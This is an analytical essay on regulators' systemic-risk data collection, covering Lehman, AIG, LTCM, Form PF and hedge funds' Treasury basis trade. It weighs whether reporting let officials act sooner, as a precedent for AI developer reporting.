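# Systemic-risk data collection in finance, medicine and biosecurity as a precedent for AI visibility

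## What regulators could not see in 2008, and the case for collecting data

Governments often require firms to send them information about risks. Drug makers report harm that patients suffer after taking their products, laboratories register the dangerous germs they hold, and since the financial crisis of 2008 hedge funds in the United States have reported what they own and owe. These reports are meant to give officials visibility, which is the ability to know who holds a risk and how large it is in time to use that knowledge. In finance the main worry is systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and impairs the whole system. Some lawmakers now want similar reports from the developers of artificial intelligence, and the record of the older regimes can be used to check that idea. It is easy to establish that officials collected the data, but harder to establish whether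 the data led them to act sooner.

In September 2008, the officials responsible for the US financial system could not say who would lose money, or how much, if the investment bank Lehman Brothers or the insurer American International Group (AIG) failed.

Leverage is the ratio of the assets an investor holds to its own money. An investor with leverage of 28 to 1 loses all its own money if its assets fall by about 3.6 percent. Lehman got much of its leverage from repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. Many repo loans last a single night, so lenders can refuse to renew them the next day. After prices move, a lender or trading partner can also make a margin call, a demand for more collateral. A borrower without spare cash has to sell assets to meet it, and if many borrowers sell at once, prices fall further and more margin calls follow.

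A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond or an interest rate. AIG's trouble came largely from credit default swaps, derivatives whose seller pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. Traders often quote derivatives by notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments, which is usually far more than either side could lose. Large firms arranged many of these contracts privately, and no agency kept a full list. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, concluded that repo and privately traded derivatives were "hidden from view".

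### Lehman and AIG, March to September 2008

The Federal Reserve had people inside Lehman Brothers for six months before the firm went bankrupt. In March 2008, after helping JPMorgan Chase take over a failing rival, Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed, the central bank's arm on Wall Street) began daily on-site monitoring of the big investment banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), which draws largely on officials' emails, records both this monitoring and a stress test that the New York Fed ran on 25 June. The test, a calculation of what would happen if lenders fled, projected that $66 billion would leave Lehman, which had $51 billion of available cash and near-cash. That left a projected shortfall of $15 billion almost twelve weeks before the bankruptcy. The Baseline Scenario's *A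 Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes the bankruptcy examiner's report on what followed. Lehman failed every test the New York Fed devised and passed one it ran itself, and apparently no agency required it to do anything in response.

Officials understood the repo danger too. On 20 July Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve official, warned the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, about JPMorgan Chase, which settled Lehman's repos each day. If JPMorgan refused to settle them one morning, the lenders would be left holding some $200 billion of Lehman's securities and would presumably dump them.

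On derivatives, Parkinson proposed in August that a group of senior bankers work through a large default in advance. Steven Shafran, a Treasury adviser, replied that this would make sense in a calmer market, but that forming the group now could spread the alarm they feared. Parkinson worried that without more information they would have no sensible plan. When New York Fed staff visited Lehman on 15 August to ask about derivatives, the visit "caused a stir", and they had to assure the bank that they were not singling it out. Parkinson wrote only on 5 September that the Fed was going to request Lehman's derivatives data. Four days later a New York Fed official circulated a list of Lehman's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its contracts. The list covered more than 1.3 million derivative deals. A summary of what large banks stood to lose followed on 11 September, and Lehman filed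 for bankruptcy on the 15th.

That August exchange is the best argument in the 2008 record for collecting data routinely. People can infer trouble when officials question one nervous bank, but not when officials ask every bank the same question every quarter.

Officials knew even less about AIG. Its federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings institutions, which in mid-August was generally comfortable with the company's cash position. New York Fed staff wrote the same day that AIG was under growing pressure. State insurance regulators could not step in because deregulation had barred them from overseeing AIG's swaps, even though these resembled insurance, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported from the commission's findings. On 12 September the New York Fed met AIG's executives and learned that the company had five to ten days of cash left and that a credit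 rating cut would trigger $10 billion of margin calls. AIG's derivatives had a notional value of $2.7 trillion, $1 trillion of it with 12 counterparties. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, later recalled that no one on a weekend team fully understood the extent and causes of AIG's problems, according to Life Insurance International. The government rescued the company days later.

The commission's findings suggest that missing data was only part of the problem. It found that officials lacked a clear grasp of the system they oversaw and believed that risk was spread out when it was concentrated. It also found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The scramble over derivatives supports the first finding, and the failed stress tests support the second. According to Courthouse News, the bankruptcy examiner Anton Valukas told Congress that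 regulators had failed to ask the right questions, and that better communication between the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversaw investment banks, would have raised concerns earlier. Better data on Lehman's counterparties would certainly have helped officials plan for its bankruptcy, but it is much less clear that the data would have led them to prevent it.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

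Officials had faced a smaller version of the problem ten years earlier. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions, and it can borrow as much as its lenders allow. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut firm that opened in 1994, ran a hedge fund that looked for related securities whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. It borrowed heavily to magnify its profits.

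In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors rushed to buy the safest bonds, and the price gaps LTCM had bet would narrow widened in nearly every market at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion of its own money and more than $125 billion of assets, or leverage of over 50 to 1.

William McDonough (1998), president of the New York Fed, told Congress how the Fed learned that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was in trouble. On 2 September LTCM's partners wrote to their investors that the fund had lost 52 percent for the year, and within days the letter was common knowledge. The partners also telephoned McDonough. On Friday 18 September he called senior people on Wall Street, and every one of them brought up LTCM unprompted. That Sunday a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the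 fund's offices and learned the broad outlines of its positions, which were much larger than other traders had imagined. On 23 September fourteen banks and brokers agreed to put in $3.6 billion. The Fed arranged the meetings but lent nothing, as Fleming and Liu recount in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. The Fed had no authority over hedge funds, and it relied on the letter, phone calls and a visit rather than on any regulatory filing.

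The following April, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets published its response, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. It recommended that large hedge funds file reports every quarter. Funds that traded futures already filed annual reports with the CFTC, and the group wanted Congress to require reports from the others. It also wanted the reports published, because it expected better-informed lenders to restrain reckless borrowers. It did not recommend regulating hedge funds directly, partly because some might move offshore.

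Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that policymakers discovered in the 2008 crisis how little they knew, particularly about lending and investing by funds, insurers and others that are not banks. Congress's main response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, was the first law to require hedge funds in general to report, and it chose confidential reports to officials over public ones. The act directed the SEC to collect reports from the advisers of private funds, a category that includes hedge funds and private equity funds, and the SEC did so from 2011 with a filing called Form PF. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that watches for risks to the whole system, and the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that supplies the council with data and analysis. The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of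 Data* (2015) describes informing the council as the primary aim of the private fund reports.

### Six conditions

The reasoning behind these laws is that if officials collect data now, they will intervene sooner later. An intervention is an official act that changes what happens in a crisis, such as lending, buying assets or closing a firm. For the argument to work, six things have to be true:

1. Coverage: the party that holds the risk has to report.
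2. Content: the form has to ask for the thing that turns out to matter.
3. Timeliness: the report has to arrive while there is still time to act.
4. Linkage: officials have to be able to join one set of reports to another.
5. Analysis: someone has to study the reports and recognise the danger.
6. Action: someone has to have the power and the will to do something about it.

None of these is far-fetched, but if each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all six holding would be only about one in four.

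LTCM is a good test of the chain because regulators were receiving reports about it all along. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the information they had.

LTCM filed with the CFTC, but much of the lending to it came from securities firms' affiliates that the SEC did not supervise. At four large firms, the share of assets held outside the regulated business grew from 22 percent in 1994 to 41 percent in 1998. When the SEC heard rumours about LTCM in August 1998 and asked brokers about their exposure, the answers suggested that any exposure was in those affiliates, which were outside the reporting perimeter, the legal line between those who must report and those who need not.

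Regulators also received the wrong information. Big securities firms voluntarily gave them a list of their 20 largest exposures to trading partners, net of collateral and usually without the partners' names. LTCM had posted collateral, so it never appeared on the list. The danger came from the gross size of its positions, which its lenders would all have had to unwind at once.

The CFTC received LTCM's statement for the end of 1997 in March 1998, a reporting lag (the time between a fact arising and an official being able to read it) of about three months. The statement showed leverage of about 28 to 1. By the end of August that figure had roughly doubled, and the next annual statement was months away. Periodic reports, which are due at fixed intervals, don't show such changes until the next report. An event report, due within a set time after a specific event such as a large loss, would have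 reached the CFTC during the crisis.

The Fed knew from a survey of banks that LTCM was one of the large funds, the CFTC had figures on its leverage, and the SEC had heard the rumours, but none of them thought its information important enough to pass on. The CFTC also saw no systemic problem in what it held. Its staff checked more than 1,000 financial statements a year for rule-breaking and found none in LTCM's, which belonged to a profitable and apparently well-capitalised fund.

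Even if someone had warned of the danger, it is unclear who would have acted. The CFTC had no power to limit a fund's borrowing. Days before the visit to LTCM's offices, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan was still telling a House committee that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

The GAO concluded that regulators might have missed the danger even with perfect coordination, partly because they looked at exposures after subtracting collateral. It also doubted that reporting could replace supervision. Reporting rules that Congress passed for the affiliates in 1990 and 1992 had not closed the gap, so the GAO wanted the SEC and CFTC to have the power to inspect those firms and set their capital requirements. A defender of reporting can fairly answer that forms designed to find systemic risk, unlike those of 1998, should do better, and Form PF is a test of that claim.

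### What counts as "sooner"

The benefit of collecting data is how much earlier officials act than they would have without it. A long delay between the first sign of trouble in the data and the officials' response means that they wasted a warning. In LTCM's case, the sign reached the CFTC in a filing in March, and the New York Fed brought the main lenders together about six months later, on 22 September. A letter and phone calls prompted that meeting, so the filing gained officials no time.

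Few cases are that clear. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the data, and officials always have other sources, such as market prices, newspapers and worried bankers. Hindsight also makes the first sign look clearer than it was. A leverage rule that flagged LTCM would also have flagged much of Wall Street, since at the end of 1998 leverage was 28 to 1 at Lehman, 30 to 1 at Merrill Lynch and 34 to 1 at Goldman Sachs.

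The opposite error, overlooking successes, is also possible. A regulator who reads a filing and quietly persuades a fund to borrow less can prevent a crisis without the public knowing. The SEC's staff point out that their examinations and investigations are generally not public, so some successes probably never come to light.

Earlier intervention is not always better. McDonough said that without August's turmoil he might well have judged the risk of LTCM's collapse differently. An intervention in March, when the fund was profitable, would have been hard to justify.

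The test also depends on what officials want the data for. Early warning, or spotting a danger before it becomes a crisis, requires all six conditions, including an analyst willing to raise an alarm when everything looks fine. Crisis response depends less on such an analyst, since everyone already knows there is a crisis and officials only need to know who is exposed and by how much. But they need answers within days or hours. The counterparty list of 9 September 2008 was data for crisis response, and it came six days before the bankruptcy.

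Data can still be useful for rule-making months or years after it is collected. A year after CFTC filings raised no alarm in the spring of 1998, the working group's report used the same kind of filing to show that at least ten hedge funds with over $100 million in capital had leverage above 10 to 1. SEC staff likewise used Form PF data to analyse reforms to money market funds, which hold short-term debt and give investors a place to keep cash. Better rules may make the next crisis less likely, but that is a different benefit from stepping in sooner when a crisis comes.

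## Form PF and what it shows of hedge funds' Treasury trades

American hedge fund managers now have to report far more than LTCM did, on a form that two agencies designed with systemic risk in mind. The second of the six conditions, content, requires the form to cover whatever turns out to matter. A trade that grew large only after the agencies finished designing the form is a fair test of that condition.

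### Who files and what they report

The SEC and CFTC wrote Form PF jointly. *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), their latest proposal to change the form, lists what the law requires a private fund's records to describe, including the fund's leverage, its exposure to trading partners, its positions, how it values them, and any side deals that give some investors better terms. The SEC can add anything else it considers necessary for assessing systemic risk, after consulting the stability council.

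An SEC-registered adviser, the firm that manages the money, has to file Form PF once it manages $150 million in private funds. In early 2025, 3,999 advisers filed, according to the SEC's *Private Funds Statistics*. Reported assets grew from $8 trillion in 2013 to more than $25 trillion. The threshold counts gross assets, without subtracting debt, so an adviser that borrows heavily crosses it sooner than one that borrows less and has the same money from investors. LTCM would have been far above every threshold the agencies have used or proposed.

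Most advisers file Form PF once a year, describing each fund's size, borrowing, investors and returns. For hedge funds, they also report strategies, exposures, main counterparties and how the fund trades. A large hedge fund adviser is one with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds, including at least one fund with net assets of $500 million or more. It files every quarter and completes a much longer section on each fund of that size, known as a qualifying hedge fund. That section gives monthly figures for the fund's long and short exposure to each type of asset, its repo borrowing and lending, its sensitivity to interest rates and its spare cash. It also covers the fund's borrowing from each significant lender. In 2023 the SEC began requiring the same advisers to report shocks such as an extraordinary loss within 72 hours.

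Form PF filings are confidential. They go to the SEC, the CFTC and the stability council, according to the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), and researchers at the Federal Reserve and the Office of Financial Research work with them. Everyone else sees only the totals that the SEC publishes and a less detailed public filing called Form ADV. Secrecy protects funds from rivals, who could trade against a fund if they knew its positions and lenders. But it also keeps the data from lenders, whose restraint the President's Working Group was counting on in 1999. Besides monitoring systemic risk, the agencies use the data in examinations and investigations of the advisers themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026).

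The first large hedge fund advisers filed Form PF in July 2012, and the SEC did not have a full set of data until March 2013, more than fourteen years after LTCM's rescue.

### Estimating the basis trade

The US government borrows by selling bonds known as Treasuries. Traders can buy the bonds outright or buy futures, which are contracts to take delivery of a bond at a set price on a later date. Mutual funds and other big investors often prefer futures, and their demand pushes futures prices slightly too high compared with the bonds. In the Treasury basis trade, a hedge fund buys the bond with borrowed money, sells the future, and earns the difference in price when the contract comes due.

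The gap on ten-year futures was only about 0.13 percent at its widest in 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Funds' Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion*. On $100 million of bonds that comes to $130,000, which is too little to justify the trade unless the fund borrows nearly the whole price. A fund that puts up $2 million and borrows the rest from repo lenders earns 6.5 percent on its own money, with leverage of 50 to 1. If repo lenders raise their rates or the futures exchange demands more collateral, the funds may all have to sell bonds at once. According to several studies, such selling contributed to the breakdown of the Treasury market in March 2020.

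Form PF does not show how big the basis trade is. The trade combines a Treasury bond with a Treasury future, and the form does not separate the two. On the version that advisers still file, they report a fund's long exposure to Treasuries as one number that covers bonds (cash Treasuries), futures and other derivatives. They report short exposure the same way.

Researchers therefore work backwards. Monin (2026), in *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*, a note from the Federal Reserve, starts from the fact that every dollar of basis trade needs a dollar of each of its three parts: a bond, a short position in futures, and a repo loan to pay for the bond. The trade can't be larger than the smallest of them. For each fund and each month, the estimate is

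basis trade = min(cash Treasuries, short Treasury derivatives, net repo borrowing)

where net repo is what the fund borrows in repo minus what it lends. Suppose a fund holds $12 billion of cash Treasuries, is short $10 billion of Treasury derivatives and has net repo borrowing of $11 billion. The estimate is $10 billion. The remaining $2 billion of bonds must serve some other purpose, such as a reserve of safe assets, and the last $1 billion of repo must pay for something else.

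Of the three inputs, only repo comes more or less straight from the form. The first two require an assumption to separate bonds from derivatives. *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade* (Barth, Beltran and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate the bonds. The method starts with a fund's gross assets and subtracts everything the form reports without derivatives mixed in, such as shares, loans and bank deposits. The remainder must be Treasuries and other bonds, and the method splits it in proportion to the exposures the fund reports to each. If the invented fund has $28 billion of assets, including $8 billion in shares and loans, $20 billion remains to be split. If it reports $15 billion of long exposure to Treasuries and $10 billion to corporate and foreign bonds, three fifths of the $20 billion, or $12 billion, goes to Treasuries.

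The assumption that a fund uses derivatives equally for both kinds of bond could easily be wrong. If the fund really had $15 billion of cash Treasuries, the minimum would still be $10 billion, because futures are the smallest part. But if it really had $8 billion, the estimate would be $2 billion too high.

A fund can hold Treasuries, short futures and repo loans for unrelated reasons, so the estimate also depends on which funds are counted. Monin includes only funds that report fixed-income arbitrage or global macro strategies (bets on broad economic trends) and whose Treasury positions rise and fall with their repo borrowing. Monin tests for this statistically and checks the results manually. The test misses funds that run the basis trade as a sideline. The estimate can also be wrong where a fund uses its repo loans mainly to buy other governments' bonds.

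With those caveats, Monin puts the basis trade at about $830 billion in September 2025, roughly double its earlier peak in early 2020. It made up 35 percent of the $2.4 trillion of long Treasury exposure held by large hedge funds. Monin also estimates a related trade, in which funds pair Treasuries with interest rate swaps instead of futures, at $305 billion. Another published estimate of the swap trade, which uses only public totals, has an upper bound of about $630 billion.

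Estimates of the basis trade vary even more. The Office of Financial Research cites estimates from the CFTC, the Federal Reserve, the Bank for International Settlements and Wall Street firms that range from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion. The studies date from March 2024 to January 2026, and the trade's growth over that period explains part of the range. But Monin acknowledges that methods showing nearly the same trend still give substantially different estimates of the trade's size.

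Form PF gives officials fairly good visibility into whether the trade is growing and which funds to contact. The list is short, because the 50 largest funds account for about 90 percent of hedge funds' Treasury exposures. The size of the trade is less clear from the filings, and a central bank deciding how many bonds to buy in a panic would need to know whether the funds might sell $400 billion or $1 trillion.

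### The missing $1.4 trillion

Form PF's figures are rough, but they have exposed a larger error in the Treasury International Capital (TIC) system, which the US Treasury uses to collect figures on securities that foreigners hold. Many hedge funds with American managers are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the TIC figures treat them as foreign investors. Barth and colleagues compared the two sources and estimated from Form PF that Cayman funds held $1.85 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2024, about $1 trillion more than in 2022. The TIC figures showed no significant increase. They were too low by about $1.4 trillion and captured roughly a quarter of the holdings.

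Repo loans probably explain the gap. American custodians, the banks that hold securities for their clients, report most foreign holdings. When a fund pledges a bond in a repo, the bond moves to someone else's account, which can look like a sale to the custodian. Under the TIC instructions, the original owner should report the bond as though the repo did not exist, but a custodian can't report a bond it no longer sees. When the researchers added the volume of one large type of repo, which hedge funds reach through a central clearing house, most of the gap disappeared, and adding data on banks' repo lending nearly closed the rest. Neither addition comes from Form PF, so this is decent evidence that the form's estimate is about right.

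The mistake also distorted other statistics. The Federal Reserve estimates American households' Treasury holdings by subtracting every other group's purchases from the total the government sells, so it counted the bonds missing from the Cayman total as household holdings. Barth and colleagues estimate that this overstated the personal saving rate by 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, when the published rate averaged 8 percent. With the correction, the Cayman Islands is the largest foreign holder of Treasuries, well ahead of Japan, China and Britain, and its hedge funds bought the equivalent of 37 percent of the net new notes and bonds issued from 2022 to 2024.

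This finding is the clearest success for the form's data. Nobody without access to the filings could have found the problem so directly. The gap had been widening since 2022, and the researchers published in October 2025. Officials are now investigating the discrepancy, and there has been an effort to repair the statistics, but the finding did not lead anyone to buy or sell anything, or to restrain a fund, any sooner.

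### The 2024 amendments and four delays

When the SEC and CFTC adopted a major revision of Form PF in February 2024, they acknowledged in the Federal Register that the form's combined figures for bonds and futures "did not reflect the role hedge funds played" in the Treasury market in March 2020.

The revised form would fix this. Its Question 32 requires a large adviser to report each qualifying fund's long and short positions by type of instrument for every month, with separate lines for Treasury notes and bonds, futures, and swaps. The first two inputs in Monin's formula would then be reported numbers, and analysts would no longer need the shakiest step, which is guessing what share of a fund's Treasury exposure consists of bonds. They would still have to infer the trade, because Question 32 sorts repo loans by length and not by the bonds that secure them, and because a fund may hold a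 bond and sell a future for unrelated reasons.

Question 32 also introduces "adjusted exposure", a second figure that offsets long and short positions in the same underlying asset, or in bonds of similar maturity. A fund with $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of matching short futures would show gross positions of $20 billion and an adjusted exposure near zero. The agencies kept both figures. The gross figure alone overstates the risk of a matched trade, while the net figure alone can hide it. The habit of looking only at net exposures was a large part of why regulators missed the risks at LTCM.

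Advisers have not had to file any of this. The agencies first set a deadline of 12 March 2025 and have postponed it four times:

| Date of decision | New deadline | Reason the agencies gave |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Awkward timing of reporting cycles |
| 11 June 2025 | 1 October 2025 | Remaining difficulties in complying |
| 17 September 2025 | 1 October 2026 | A review of the whole form |
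| 31 August 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Time to consider comments on a new proposal |

The review followed a memorandum of 20 January 2025 in which President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules not yet in effect. If the latest date holds, advisers will start reporting bonds separately from futures more than seven years after the crisis that showed the need for this.

In *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), the rule that made the fourth delay, the CFTC and SEC concede that officials will have to do without the new information if a significant market event happens in the meantime. They also concede that many advisers may already have spent much of the money needed to build the new reporting systems, which would reduce the savings from the delay. The CFTC's record of the vote lists only its chairman in favour.

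Another postponement would not be surprising. In *Form PF Compliance Date Extended for 4th Time* (2026), AIMA, a trade association for fund managers, expects final rules before the end of June 2027 and notes that the agencies suggested a twelve-month transition after adopting them. On that timetable, the new requirements would not apply until 2028.

### The April 2026 proposal

The proposal that prompted the fourth delay would raise both of the form's main thresholds. The SEC's release estimates what the agencies would still see:

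| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for filing at all (private fund assets) | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Share of SEC-registered private fund advisers that file | 70% | 40% |
| Share of private fund assets that they report | 96% | 94% |
| Threshold for large hedge fund advisers (hedge fund assets) | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of hedge fund advisers that report quarterly | 26% | 9% |
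| Share of hedge fund assets that they report quarterly | 92% | 81% |
| Share of hedge fund assets in the detailed section on qualifying funds | 84% | 74% |

The first change seems worth making. About 1,700 advisers, with average assets of $297 million, would stop filing, and the agencies would lose Form PF data on 2 percent of the assets. They would still have those firms' public Form ADV filings.

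The second change would lose more data, since quarterly reports would cover 81 percent of hedge fund assets instead of 92 percent. The agencies reply that this is close to their original expectation in 2011, when they thought the $1.5 billion threshold would capture just over 80 percent of the industry. A threshold of $5 billion would keep 86 percent. The regulators went much further than the industry had asked. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge fund managers, proposed $2.5 billion in a marked-up version of the form that it sent them in December 2025 (MFA 2026).

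For the basis trade, the higher threshold probably makes little difference. If 50 funds have 90 percent of $4 trillion in gross Treasury exposures, they average more than $70 billion each, and their advisers would mostly be well above $10 billion. The threshold matters more for detecting new kinds of trade. The agencies warn that too high a threshold could leave them with an unrepresentative group of funds, make them miss emerging trends and delay their learning that a fund is in distress. They considered $10 billion low enough to avoid this, but share of assets is a poor guide to that judgement, because a new kind of trade can begin in mid-sized firms and grow.

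The agencies would also delete several questions, including those on the daily volatility of a fund's returns, the collateral that a fund receives and reuses, and its concentrated positions in particular assets. They would drop the event reports on missed margin calls and one of the two ways of calculating adjusted exposure.

Question 34 covers turnover, the value of what a fund trades each month. In 2024 the agencies expanded it because the turnover figures for March 2020 had been too aggregated to give a full picture of trading in Treasuries and Treasury futures. In 2026 they proposed to remove it. They now say that turnover is an imprecise signal, since high turnover may just mean that a fund trades often, and that the figures are laborious to compile, since a large fund can make ten thousand trades in a day. They think officials can approximate turnover from a fund's positions and strategy.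 That seems optimistic for a crisis, when a fund might sell and buy back a great deal between month-ends. Two months after the proposal, Monin's note still used turnover data from Form PF to show how much hedge funds' trading in Treasuries had grown.

The proposal keeps Question 32's separation of bonds from futures. That separation is still delayed, along with the questions the two agencies want to remove, because they postponed the 2024 form as a single package. In their analysis, the agencies consider a shorter delay and a longer one, but not letting the uncontested questions take effect first. That option might have required advisers to rebuild their systems twice.

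### The industry's objection

Hedge fund managers say that much of the form makes them invent data. In a June 2026 comment letter, MFA argues that the 2023 and 2024 amendments nearly doubled the form's size, and that the form is organised around legal entities while advisers manage risk across a whole group of related funds. Advisers therefore have to allocate positions among entities, and each uses its own rule. MFA says such questions need "a high degree of fiction" and that the extra detail makes the answers less comparable. It wants the form limited to data that firms already keep for their own purposes. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has also complained that advisers need costly legal help to complete the form, which takes money away from investing.

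The association has a point about some of the questions, and by 2026 the agencies agreed. They found that some advisers calculated volatility for only some of their funds and others used methods that did not match the form's, so firms were building special calculations out of approximations, which was expensive and produced figures of little value. They also accepted that the second adjusted-exposure calculation largely duplicated the first.

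The objection is much weaker for the division between bonds and futures. A fund doesn't have to invent this split, because it settles bonds and futures in different places and posts collateral for them separately. The association's letter welcomes the deletion of six questions, but this is not one of them. When the agencies first proposed the division, a securities industry group did oppose every new monthly figure as costly and no more useful than quarterly ones. The agencies answered that monthly figures reveal trends that quarter-end figures miss. Two advocacy groups, Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, supported the agencies, and Better Markets argued that combined figures make it hard to see what hedge funds are doing when markets are unstable.

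The 2024 release also responds on comparability, arguing that the old form's flexibility was itself the problem. Advisers could report a family of linked funds together or separately, and firms chose differently. Large advisers also had to add up exposures across all their hedge funds, which could make a position in one fund appear to cancel out a position in another. In some filings, the figures for individual funds added up to more than the adviser's reported total.

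If each firm uses its own methods, someone still has to make assumptions to put the numbers on a common basis. The form in use lets an adviser report a fund's sensitivity to interest rates in one of three ways: as duration (how far the bonds' prices move when rates change), as the bonds' average time to maturity, or as an equivalent amount of ten-year bonds. Monin has to convert all three to a common measure before comparing funds, and notes that the conversion could distort the estimate of the swap trade. On the 2024 form, every adviser would use the same measure.

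## How quickly reports arrive: the Treasury market in March 2020 and April 2025

Separating bonds from futures would make Form PF easier to interpret, but it would not arrive any sooner. The market for US government bonds stopped working normally in March 2020 and came under strain again in April 2025. Hedge funds were selling both times, and officials did not receive the filings recording those sales until months later.

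### The lag in a quarterly report

Large hedge fund advisers have 60 days after the end of a quarter to file Form PF, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Form PF To Require Current Reporting and Amend Reporting Requirements* (2022). If a fund bought Treasuries on 2 January 2020 and kept them, the purchase would belong in the report for the quarter that ended on 31 March. That report was due on 30 May, so the lag could be as long as 149 days. A crisis on 12 March would come 70 days after the purchase and 79 days before the deadline.

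If advisers file at the deadline, the lag averages about 105 days, falling to 60 days for a position taken on the last day of the quarter. For advisers whose financial year follows the calendar, the newest filings officials could have read on 12 March described positions at the end of December. The form's exposure figures cover only the end of each month, so they omit any position that a fund opens and closes within the same month.

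Officials can read a filing as soon as it arrives, but everyone else has to wait much longer for research based on it. Federal Reserve economists published their first detailed study of hedge funds in the March 2020 episode fifteen months later, in June 2021. The agencies had the filings by about the end of May 2020, but somebody still had to separate the bonds from the futures before the numbers meant much.

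### March 2020

In most crises investors buy Treasuries for safety, which raises their prices and lowers their yields (the interest rate a buyer earns). In early March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, investors instead sold Treasuries to raise cash. By the second week of the month, long-term yields were rising and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices had widened sharply. Dealers, the banks and brokers that normally buy from anyone who wants to sell, were running out of capacity to hold more bonds.

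| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2018 to February 2020 | Hedge funds' gross Treasury exposures double to $2.4 trillion |
| 31 December 2019 | Date of the newest positions that filings could show in mid-March |
| Second week of March 2020 | Trading in Treasuries breaks down |
| 15 March 2020 | The Federal Reserve announces that it will buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries |
| 23 March 2020 | The Federal Reserve removes the limit on its purchases |
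| 30 May 2020 | Deadline for filings covering January to March |
| June and October 2021 | Federal Reserve economists publish estimates from those filings |

The Federal Reserve also lent more through repo, opened a lending facility for dealers and temporarily relaxed a capital rule for banks. Trading returned to normal after these measures.

Form PF already contained a lot of relevant information before the crisis. *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021) estimates that large hedge funds held more than $1 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2019, excluding derivatives, 72 percent more than in early 2018. The 50 funds with the largest positions accounted for 85 percent of gross exposures in early 2020, up from around 70 percent two years earlier, and they had also become markedly more leveraged.

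A lag of a few months hardly matters for a build-up that took two years. An analyst reading the filings in the autumn of 2019 could have seen most of the growth, and could have worked out roughly what the funds were doing by comparing Form PF with the totals of futures positions that the CFTC publishes every week. Hedge funds' short positions on Form PF grew in step with their short futures in the CFTC's figures. Their long positions grew too, but their long futures did not, so they must have been buying actual bonds. Their repo borrowing had also grown faster than their repo lending. Together, these facts are strong evidence of the basis trade. Form PF was therefore timely enough for early warning in 2020, and if an agency missed the danger, the reason would lie in its analysis or its powers.

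Once the crisis began, reports arrived too slowly. Officials could see market prices and the strain on dealers, and they heard from traders, many of whom blamed hedge funds for dumping their basis trades. Officials could not check that claim. Kruttli, Monin and colleagues write in *LTCM Redux?* (2024) that market participants and the agencies were "unable to determine" at the time whether hedge funds were steadying the market or adding to the stress. The SEC conceded in 2022 that Form PF data is "often stale" during fast-moving events.

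The CFTC's weekly futures totals would have been a little more useful. They come out three days after the date they describe, and they showed leveraged funds cutting their short Treasury futures by about $71 billion in March. But they combine whole categories of traders, so they don't identify individual traders, and they don't include bond holdings.

Faster filings would probably have brought the Federal Reserve in no more than a few days sooner. It announced its purchases on the Sunday after the worst week. Officials could see from prices that the market had broken, and the remedy, offering to buy, was the same whoever was selling. Form PF therefore fails the strict test in March 2020, but the failure mattered less than one might expect because the Fed intervened quickly anyway.

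### Why the funds sold

The filings helped explain what had happened. Kruttli and colleagues used Form PF's figures on how much each fund borrowed from each of its main lenders to test the obvious theory that lenders had cut off the hedge funds, as repo lenders had done to investment banks in 2008.

The study compared what the same fund borrowed from different dealers at the same time, because a difference between funds might only mean that one wanted to borrow less. If dealers were rationing credit, those under the most pressure should have cut lending the most. The study measured pressure in three ways: whether the dealer belonged to one of the largest global banks, which face the strictest rules; how close its parent was to its minimum capital ratio; and how much cash the bank's corporate customers had suddenly drawn from their credit lines.

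None of the three measures explained a cut in lending. The largest banks lent 11 to 13 percent more to their hedge fund clients than other dealers did, and the other two measures made no detectable difference. The average fund's repo borrowing hardly changed during the month, and lenders did not demand more collateral or shorten their loans. A Federal Reserve survey of dealers also found no pullback in mid-March. Dealers lent more to funds that did more business with them, so the researchers think they protected their most valuable clients.

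The funds sold anyway. The June 2021 version of *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2021) put the average loss among funds trading Treasuries at 7 percent in March 2020 and the cut in their exposures at close to 20 percent. The 2024 version puts the loss at 10 percent and the cut at about 25 percent. The direction is the same in both, but the estimates changed even though the researchers had the full filings and years to study them.

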